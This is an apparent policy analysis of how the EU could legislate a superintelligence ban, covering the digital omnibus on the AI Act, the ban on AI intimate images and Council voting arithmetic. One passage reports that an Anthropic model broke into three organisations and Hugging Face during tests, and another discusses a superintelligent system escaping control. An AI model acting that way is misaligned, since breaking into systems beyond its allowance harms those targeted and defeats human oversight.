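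The Commission is more willing to negotiate with other countries than to propose a prohibition. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. Von der Leyen thought working with Congress would open a discussion about global rules but would take time. Her commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The head of the UN wants countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

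None of them has called for a prohibition, and *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement to a UN meeting by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), welcomes new AI capabilities and promises investment in them. A government that wants the Union to seek a ban would have to get the Council to include it in the negotiating mandate. If the governments cannot agree on whether the Union or the member states should sign the treaty, any of them can ask the Court of Justice for an opinion before it is concluded.

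## How the digital omnibus added a prohibition and delayed other rules

Parliament and the Council have once added a prohibition to the AI Act that the Commission had not proposed. They did so in the digital omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the Act according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The same law postponed many of the Act's rules and relaxed others. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can therefore use its history as a guide to procedure, but the politics are less encouraging.

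### Why the Commission wanted to amend the Act

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, together with a bill on data use and data protection and another on digital wallets for businesses. It was part of a wider campaign to make European companies more competitive. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had reported to the Commission that the EU was falling behind the United States, partly because regulation held back innovation. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the final vote, traces the omnibus to that report and to one on the single market by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify EU laws on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence.

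The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such requirements into tests that a company can run, and the Act presumes that a company meeting the standards complies. But the standards were late, and some member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Companies would have had to start working out for themselves what "appropriate" meant on 2 August 2026.

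Businesses used these delays to argue for more time. *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, mentions repeated complaints about late standards and the cost of compliance. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

### From proposal to law

The table combines the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) with Parliament's vote counts. The June committee vote comes from Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

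| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission makes its proposal | | | |
| 13 March 2026 | Council agrees its position | | | |
| 18 March | Parliament's committees agree a draft position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | | | |
| 2 June | Parliament's committees approve the deal | 93 | 4 | 15 |
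| 16 June | Parliament adopts the law | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| 29 June | Council adopts the law | | | |
| 27 July | Law enters into force | | | |

The digital omnibus took a little over seven months from proposal to adoption, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself, even though talks broke down in April over AI in industrial products. Legislators probably moved quickly mainly because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. Those who wanted to delay these rules needed a deal before then, which gave bargaining power to those who wanted something else in the same law.

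Parliament's support fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in June. Opposition grew by only 12 votes, while abstentions rose by 151. Many MEPs apparently wanted neither to endorse the final deal nor to defeat it.

### What the omnibus changed

Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later. The Commission had wanted the starting dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the March vote, cites the need for predictability as the reason for fixed dates.

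Other changes have no end date. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) exempts machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Some privileges for small companies now extend to somewhat larger ones. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so software that only makes a product more convenient does not become high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody.

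They also rejected some of the Commission's ideas. According to Sidley, the Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they consider exempt. The final law still requires registration, but in a shorter form. The Commission would also have given providers of existing AI generators until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, but the law set the deadline at 2 December 2026.

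#### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The omnibus barely affected the rules most relevant to superintelligence. Providers of systemic-risk models have the same duties as before, and the threshold of 10^25 operations is unchanged. However, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice "general validity" by a formal act, and now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This makes little difference to a ban, because signing a code remains voluntary.

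Legislators did not postpone the AI Office's powers over models either. In May an EU spokesperson said that the Office would get access to models, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began in August, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The same article reports that thirty MEPs warned in a letter on 4 May, three days before the provisional deal, that the EU was "ill-equipped" to handle advanced tools such as Anthropic's Mythos. They asked for new cybersecurity rules, not for limits on what companies may build.

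The AI Office gained more power over AI systems. It alone supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, as well as most systems that companies build on their own models. For these systems, its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal records, and order the company to give them access to the AI. The Office can make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. If a national authority suspects an infringement, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

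Inspectors enforcing a training ban would need similar powers to find out what a data centre was computing. But the new powers apply to AI systems, so legislators would have to extend them to models in training. They would also have to find the staff. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

### Deregulation or delay

Greens/EFA, which negotiated on the law in Parliament, described the proposed omnibus as an attempt to deregulate "under the pretext of cutting red tape" in a March press release, *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU*. Its negotiator Kim van Sparrentak objected particularly to a centre-right plan to take medical devices, toys and smart glasses out of the Act. She said this would replace one standard with twelve and draw Europe into a "race to the bottom" with the United States.

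Supporters described the law in different ways. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, led Parliament's work on it with the Irish liberal Michael McNamara. She told the chamber that "we have over-regulated Europe", according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images*. She also spoke of pressing "the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara presented the law as a way to extend some deadlines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture", in remarks published by the European Parliament.

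McNamara's description is more accurate for the high-risk rules. Most of the requirements remain, and late standards were a real obstacle to applying them. The Greens are right about machinery and staff training, where the change is permanent, but they also helped keep toys and medical devices within the Act. For those products, the Commission may lift a requirement only where another EU law protects people at least as well. If the standards are late again and legislators postpone the high-risk rules a second time, it will be much harder to call the change a delay.

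Legislators barely changed the rules on systemic-risk models, so neither description fits those rules, and the omnibus doesn't show that the EU has stopped caring about the most capable AI. Still, a superintelligence ban would need votes from MEPs who agree with Kokalari that Europe has too many rules. Some of them voted for a new prohibition in June, and the way it got into the omnibus helps explain why.

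### How the ban on intimate images got into the omnibus

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, a new image-editing feature. Within days people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The Commission called the content "clearly illegal" and later opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers and then restricted it wherever such images are illegal, but AI Forensics found that users could still get around these limits.

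On 15 January, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission to ban these tools under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) also reports that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for completing the first yearly review of the prohibited practices. In March, The Next Web expected the review to finish in April. By then, both Parliament and the Council had put a ban in their own texts. A government that hopes to get a superintelligence ban through the yearly review should not count on the Commission finishing it on time.

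The omnibus offered a faster way because it was already before both institutions. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the lead MEPs left a ban out of their first draft, but the Commission hinted that the omnibus might be a good moment to act. The hint mattered because the Commission could have made the amendment much harder to pass by opposing it.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the ban. The Greens say it came from their amendment and that they "had to push hard against Conservatives". Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits McNamara. The Next Web emphasises the Council, where France and Spain championed the ban and, with Germany and Slovakia, threatened to block the whole omnibus without it. These accounts can all be true, because the Greens and McNamara worked on Parliament's text,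 while the four governments, which together had enough votes to stop the law, secured the ban in the Council's text.

The Council added the ban on 10 March, three days before it agreed its position. On 11 March, the main groups in Parliament also agreed on a ban, and the Commission confirmed in a letter to an MEP that no existing EU law banned AI systems capable of making such images. A tool could therefore be lawful even if the images it made were illegal. The letter made it hard for opponents to argue that the AI Act already solved the problem.

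Supporters of a superintelligence ban could seek a similar admission by having an MEP ask the Commission in writing whether any EU law forbids companies from training a model they do not know how to control. If the Commission answered no, the gap would be on record. Supporters would also need a suitable bill, which might be a second postponement of the high-risk rules. The Commission would have to propose that postponement before December 2027. As in 2026, a few governments could make their support for the delay conditional on a ban, provided the Commission did not resist.

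The Council held its final vote about six months after the Grok scandal, and the ban took effect eleven months after the scandal, on 2 December 2026. Companies had slightly more than four months between the law's entry into force and that date.

### What the ban forbids

The digital omnibus added two points to Article 5, and the Commission counts them as one prohibition. One covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material.

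A provider may not release a system intended to make such material. The ban also covers a system made for another purpose, such as an image editor, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce the material without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent this. A business or public body that uses AI breaks the law only if it uses a system to make the material, so it may still use an inadequately protected image editor for other work.

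Parliament's March position exempted systems with "effective safety measures" from the prohibition, and the final law defines these measures more closely. A provider can, for example, remove certain images from the training data, train the model to refuse requests, or filter its output. Under recital 12, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

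The ban also does not cover cartoons, medical images made with consent, or small changes to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background. Police and safety testers may generate child sexual abuse material where national law allows it. The ban applies to providers only from release onwards. In recital 14, legislators cite these limits to argue that the ban is a proportionate restriction on free expression and business.

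#### The first day

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), citing research for the Green MEPs, reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission had sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such tools from spreading.

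One day is too short to judge a law, and the Act's heavy fines may yet have an effect. Inspectors would also find it easier to detect violations of a ban on superintelligence, because a training run above 10^27 operations needs a very large data centre, whereas anyone can set up an undressing site cheaply and move it abroad. But a ban would depend just as much on an authority willing to act, and European inspectors cannot enter a data centre outside the EU.

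### How a superintelligence ban compares

The ban on intimate images had three political advantages: its victims were identifiable, its definition was narrow, and it cost European industry little.

#### Victims

The Grok images showed real people, and some victims of similar tools were politicians. In October Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, told MEPs that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page, counts 147 politicians across Europe among the victims, 138 of them women. These figures appeared after the vote, but the January images had already made the harm hard to deny.

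Superintelligence has no victims yet because nobody has built it. The nearest equivalents are Hugging Face and the three organisations that an Anthropic model broke into during tests. They are identifiable, but existing models harmed them, and an opponent can answer that better-secured tests would have prevented the harm. Supporters fear harm to everyone, which is a stronger moral reason for a ban than any single incident but a weaker political one, because no MEP can point to a particular constituent who needs protection. A serious accident would change that, but the ban is meant to prevent such an accident.

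#### Definition

Even the narrow ban took a lot of drafting. Recital 12 runs to several pages and explains, among other things, what counts as a realistic picture and which parts of the body are intimate. Most people can still look at an image and agree on whether it falls under the ban, but no comparable check exists for AI that outperforms humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks".

A compute threshold would be just as precise and easier to check, but it measures the computation used in training, not the danger. A superintelligence ban can therefore be clearly defined, but the definition cannot yet match the reason for the ban as closely as the definition of intimate images matches the reason for prohibiting them.

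The rule on safeguards is the most tempting part to copy. A Union ban could forbid developers from training a model if a loss of control is reasonably foreseeable, unless they have adequate safeguards. MEPs have already accepted this principle for images.

The wording would need to be stricter, however. The law is written for situations like an image tool's filter failing occasionally, which the provider can repair after a complaint. A developer might have no chance to correct a superintelligent system that had escaped. Matching the state of the art would also not be enough if the best available safeguards did not work. The drafter should require proof that safeguards work before training, or at least before each large increase in capability, rather than accept a promise to fix problems later.

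#### Industrial cost

The image ban had little effect on European industry. No major European company depends on undressing apps, and providers of general image tools can comply by adding safeguards while selling the same product. Legislators could therefore ban the practice and still tell voters that they were reducing the burden on business.

A ban on superintelligence would conflict with plans the Commission is promoting. According to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), von der Leyen said after the Dublin summit in November that the EU needed €500 billion of investment in AI, including for computing power and its own frontier models. She expects the money to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. A ban could allow most frontier models, since they are not superintelligence, but investors might hesitate to fund data centres if the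 law forbade the largest projects those centres could run.

A ban with a threshold of 10^28 operations, rather than 10^27, would hardly affect European plans for now. A planned gigafactory that could reach 10^27 operations in just under four months would need more than three years to reach 10^28. But the higher threshold would also let American developers sell models in Europe that had used up to ten times as much computing power.

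Supporters could also point out that the companies closest to superintelligence are American, so a ban on sales would initially cost European developers less than American ones. That argument is more likely to persuade governments that have given up on building frontier models than those that still hope for a national champion.

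## French and German industrial priorities and the votes in the Council

France still hopes for a national champion in frontier AI, while Germany's government is more concerned with machine makers that want to use AI in their products. Both governments have asked for looser AI rules, but a ban on superintelligence would threaten France's plans much more directly. This difference matters in the Council because the two countries together have nearly the share of the EU population needed to block a law.

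### France's stake in frontier models

Arthur Mensch and two other French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has invested in the company, and the defence ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres. Three months later, Bpifrance, Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX announced a 1.4-gigawatt computing campus near Paris.

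If each chip on that campus used two kilowatts, including cooling, the site could run about 700,000 of them. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would reach the example bill's threshold of 10^27 operations in just over two weeks. An unconditional ban at that threshold would therefore forbid the kind of training run that makes such a large campus worth building.

Mistral does not present itself as pursuing superintelligence. Mensch told the New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, the term many laboratories use for AI that matches people at most tasks. A ban on training "with the aim of creating superintelligence" might therefore not affect Mistral, while a compute limit would restrict it once its models grew large enough. France could more easily accept the part of clause A that bans training with this aim, but that part is also harder to enforce.

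#### The 2023 paper with Germany and Italy

France has already tried to keep binding rules away from its developers. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, then the term for general-purpose models. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They therefore wanted the law to regulate applications, while developers would follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first.

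The three governments represented about 47% of the EU's population, but they could not block the Act without a fourth state. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for systemic-risk models. Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out longest, but in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. The opponents won some concessions, including relief for open-source models and a large role for codes of practice.

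The paper is weaker evidence of Germany's position today, because it came from the government before Merz's, when the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha still hoped to compete with OpenAI. In 2024 Aleph Alpha's founder said that having a European language model was not enough for a business, and the company turned to helping customers use AI.

#### Macron's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Macron was not among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call in September 2026. On 9 November, he responded to the growing alarm about frontier AI by hosting the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Macron saw "real risks to our collective security". He wanted independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for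 developers.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) covers the stages before release that clauses A and B would restrict. Developers promise to have mechanisms to shut models down, "including during training and internal use", and to meet safety standards set or recognised by national authorities throughout a model's lifecycle. Mistral signed, so France's president and its leading developer both accept that a model may need to be stopped before anyone sells it.

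The signatories of the Paris Call did not agree on when a developer must stop, and they did not ask anyone to slow down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the call was too weak, and the article notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral publishes many of its models this way.

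Three weeks later Macron again called for speed. On 2 December the Élysée published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) and announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for research on sovereign European AI. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he wanted more public and private money so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. Europe can hardly catch up with American developers if it also forbids training runs as large as the ones they already use.

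Macron does support some prohibitions. France championed the ban on AI-generated intimate images, and a 2026 Euronews headline reads *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children*. Neither ban would prevent Mistral from training a larger model.

France elects a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) reports that the candidates broadly agree that the country should prepare for the upheaval AI will cause. They disagree about how to achieve technological sovereignty and what part Europe should play. A president who wanted less EU regulation would make a Union ban harder still. Even one who trusted Brussels more than Macron does would probably want to protect Mistral.

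### Germany's campaign for industrial AI

German governments have little to protect in frontier AI but much in machinery, cars and medical technology. In October 2025, Merz's government sent Brussels more than ten pages of requests for the digital omnibus, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Some requests went well beyond the usual minor amendments.

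In April 2026, Merz himself promised at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial fair, to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", as Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes him telling German chief executives that he would "push to ease the regulatory burden in the EU on AI".

He argued that the AI Act could duplicate existing rules. A manufacturer must already comply with EU machinery law before selling a robot arm. If software controls one of the arm's safety functions, the AI Act could require a second set of documents and checks for the same machine. The German machinery association VDMA argued in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that machine safety law already covered the use of AI, so legislators could remove the overlap without creating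 a loophole.

#### The breakdown in April

The dispute was over Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU instead writes AI requirements into the product laws. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A, including those on machinery, toys and medical devices, to Section B.

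Germany backed the idea, but most of the Council did not. Agence Europe names Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Slovakia among the opponents. On 23 April, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Germany's best hope was now the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group in Parliament to which Merz's Christian Democrats belong.

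The negotiators met again at the end of the month and gave up around 2 am, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, called the outcome a "German EPP coup together with the far right" in Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*. The press release also accuses Merz and von der Leyen of ordering the delay. This is an opponent's account, but nobody disputes that Merz had publicly asked for what the EPP demanded.

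#### The Social Democrats' letter

Part of Merz's coalition disagreed with him. One day before the talks, the Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote to their colleagues in the European Parliament under the heading "VERY URGENT! Trilogue on AI Digital Omnibus". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, summarising a Euractiv report, says they wanted to keep one set of AI rules for all industries. They expected the exemptions to create inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and to help foreign companies more than European ones.

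A similar split over a superintelligence ban could lead Germany to abstain, as German coalitions traditionally do in the Council when the governing parties cannot agree. Under qualified majority voting, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so supporters of a ban would have to persuade both parties.

#### What Germany got

The deal of 7 May moved machinery to Section B. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that this will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. Medical devices stayed in Section A, and the law firm Taylor Wessing regards the question of whether the high-risk rules apply to them as settled. Germany had hoped for more but decided to approve the compromise, according to government sources in Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

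Germany, the EU's most populous member state, won one of the main exemptions it wanted, with the support of the biggest group in Parliament. Its large population helps it block a law, but like any other member state it needs a majority to change one.

The campaign has continued in other forms. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, has been the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June 2026. Uuk reports that in November Snabe presented plans to get more industrial companies to use AI, which will lead to a blueprint for an EU strategy.

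### The Berlin summit

Macron and Merz combined the two agendas at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed the omnibus. Macron said Europe should design its own technology and not remain a customer of American and Chinese companies. Companies pledged more than €12 billion in investment.

France and Germany asked for a twelve-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the omnibus later postponed them by at least that long. Because those rules concern applied AI, the request served German industry at least as much as it served Mistral.

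SAP, Germany's largest software company, and the French company Mistral also announced an agreement to work with both governments on AI for public administration. SAP would supply business software and Mistral the models. If more German companies come to depend on Mistral for models, Germany will gain an interest in French frontier models that no German laboratory gives it.

### Whether German industry could live with a ban

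Manufacturers do not need superintelligence to inspect welds or predict when a bearing will fail. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia have built an "industrial AI cloud" in Munich with about 10,000 chips. On the same assumption of 10^15 operations per second per chip, it would take more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. A ban that covered only training runs of that size would barely affect the computing that German manufacturers use today.

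Merz's statements are mostly consistent with this. He signed the Finnish and Norwegian call five months after demanding relief for industrial AI. On 2 November he said that AI must follow human values and that its rapid development did not justify haste regardless of the consequences, according to freenet.de's *Merz: KI muss sich an menschlichen Werten orientieren* (2026). These positions are compatible if he sees frontier models and machine tools as separate problems.

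But the separation is incomplete. Merz's coalition agreed in 2025 to bring at least one of the EU's AI gigafactories to Germany, and a threshold of 10^27 operations would limit what developers could train there. Germany is also missing from the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as of the first day, with others still able to join. The Dutch government's list the next day had nine, still without Germany. Its absence is weak evidence, since governments stay away from declarations for many reasons, but it leaves the call from September as Merz's main commitment on frontier AI.

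A ban on sales and customer use would concern German industry much more. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, but the largest models of 2026 may have passed 10^27 operations. If a Union ban kept these models out of Europe, German engineering companies would lose tools that their American competitors could still buy. Merz would then have the same reason to oppose the ban as he had to oppose the machinery rules.

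Supporters could reduce this problem by raising the threshold or by using the conditional wording of the draft Union ban, which allows any model that the AI Office has found controllable. France would still object to the condition, because Mistral would need permission before training. Germany could accept the condition if the models its companies buy were likely to meet it. Germany is therefore easier to win over, provided the ban leaves existing industrial tools on the market.

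### How many votes a ban would need

The Council would adopt a ban based on Article 114 TFEU by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 governments must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. To block a law on population grounds, opponents need more than 35% of the population and at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a law by themselves. Any 13 governments can also block a law, however small their countries are, because only 14 would remain to support it.

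The Council updates its population figures every year. In the 2026 figures, Germany has about 18.6% of the EU's population and France about 15.2%. Their combined 33.8% is 1.2 percentage points short of the 35% needed for a blocking minority. The gap is about 5.4 million people, less than the population of Denmark.

France and Germany would need at least two more states. Two very small ones, such as Malta and Cyprus, would not add enough people, but Bulgaria and Croatia would. The table shows some combinations, with rounded population shares, to illustrate the arithmetic and not to predict how these governments would vote.

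| Opponents of a ban | Share of EU population | Could they block it? |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 33.8% | No, they lack two states and 1.2 points |
| France, Germany and Italy | 46.9% | No, they lack a fourth state |
| France, Germany, Bulgaria and Croatia | 36.1% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Poland and Czechia | 38.9% | Yes, even if Germany supports the ban |
| Germany, Italy, Czechia and Sweden | 36.4% | Yes, even if France supports the ban |
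| Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania | 36.3% | Yes, even if France and Germany support the ban |

If France and Germany both opposed a ban, its supporters could lose only one more government, or a few of the smallest, and still pass it. Without Germany, France would need partners with almost 20% of the EU population to block it. Italy, Poland and any fourth state would be enough, but France would have to persuade two large countries to join it.

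Italy is the most important possible partner. In January 2026 France tried to stop the EU from signing a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland also voted against it, and Belgium abstained, but these six states had about 31% of the EU's population, too little to block the agreement. Italy hesitated before supporting it. Adding Italy's 13.1% to the other six states' share would have been enough to block it.

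#### Which governments might join France and Germany

Italy would probably be the first government they approached, since it signed the 2023 paper. Domyn, a developer of large models in Milan, also joined the Paris Call, although the Italian government did not. Poland was open to postponing parts of the AI Act in 2025, and Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, publicly asked for a pause. Sweden held an election in September 2026, so his view may no longer be the government's. Sweden still has a commercial reason for caution, because Mistral announced in February that it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres there.

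These positions concern the AI Act's burden on business, and none of these governments is known to have taken a position on banning superintelligence. A government that wants less paperwork for hiring software might still accept a ban on something no company sells yet. But ministers who have spent two years telling voters that the EU regulates too much would need a strong reason to support a new prohibition.

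France and Germany may not need a formal blocking minority to weaken or delay a ban. The Council usually looks for broad agreement before it votes, and the government chairing it would hesitate to force through a ban against both countries. It is more likely to offer them a higher threshold or a later starting date. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy won concessions without having enough votes to block the AI Act.

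### Governments that want stronger frontier rules

Leaders of eight EU member states were among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Latvia's signatory was its president, who does not sit in the Council. Finland and the Netherlands also signed the Paris Call, so they have the most consistent record of supporting controls on frontier AI. Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands opposed Germany's plan to remove industrial products from the AI Act's direct rules.

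These eight states have about 38% of the EU's population, which is enough to block any future omnibus that would weaken the duties for systemic-risk models. Without Germany they would have only 19%, so Merz's position matters as much to defending the existing rules as it does to a ban.

Passing a new law is much harder. If all eight supported a ban, they would need at least seven more governments with another 27% of the population. If France joined them, they would need six more governments and less than another 12% of the population. Poland, Belgium and Austria would meet the population requirement, and three small states would provide the remaining votes.

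Even the most sympathetic governments have industrial interests to protect. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Ireland depends heavily on American technology companies for jobs and tax revenue. The Dutch and Irish governments have both called for testing and international oversight, which these companies can accept more easily than a ban.

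### When one government is enough

This arithmetic applies only if the Commission proposes the ban or at least accepts it. If Parliament added a ban to another bill against the Commission's wishes, Article 293 TFEU would require the Council to approve the amendment unanimously. France could then block it alone by voting against, and so could Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's population. Abstentions do not prevent unanimity, so a divided German government that abstained would not block a ban the Commission opposed, though it would help to defeat one the Commission had proposed.

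If the bill reaches conciliation, the last stage of the procedure, the Council can again decide by qualified majority instead of unanimity. A committee of representatives of the 27 governments and an equal number of MEPs has six weeks to agree on a joint text. Supporters would first have to get the bill through two readings without the Commission withdrawing it. Conciliation has also become rare because the institutions now settle most laws earlier, as they did with the omnibus.
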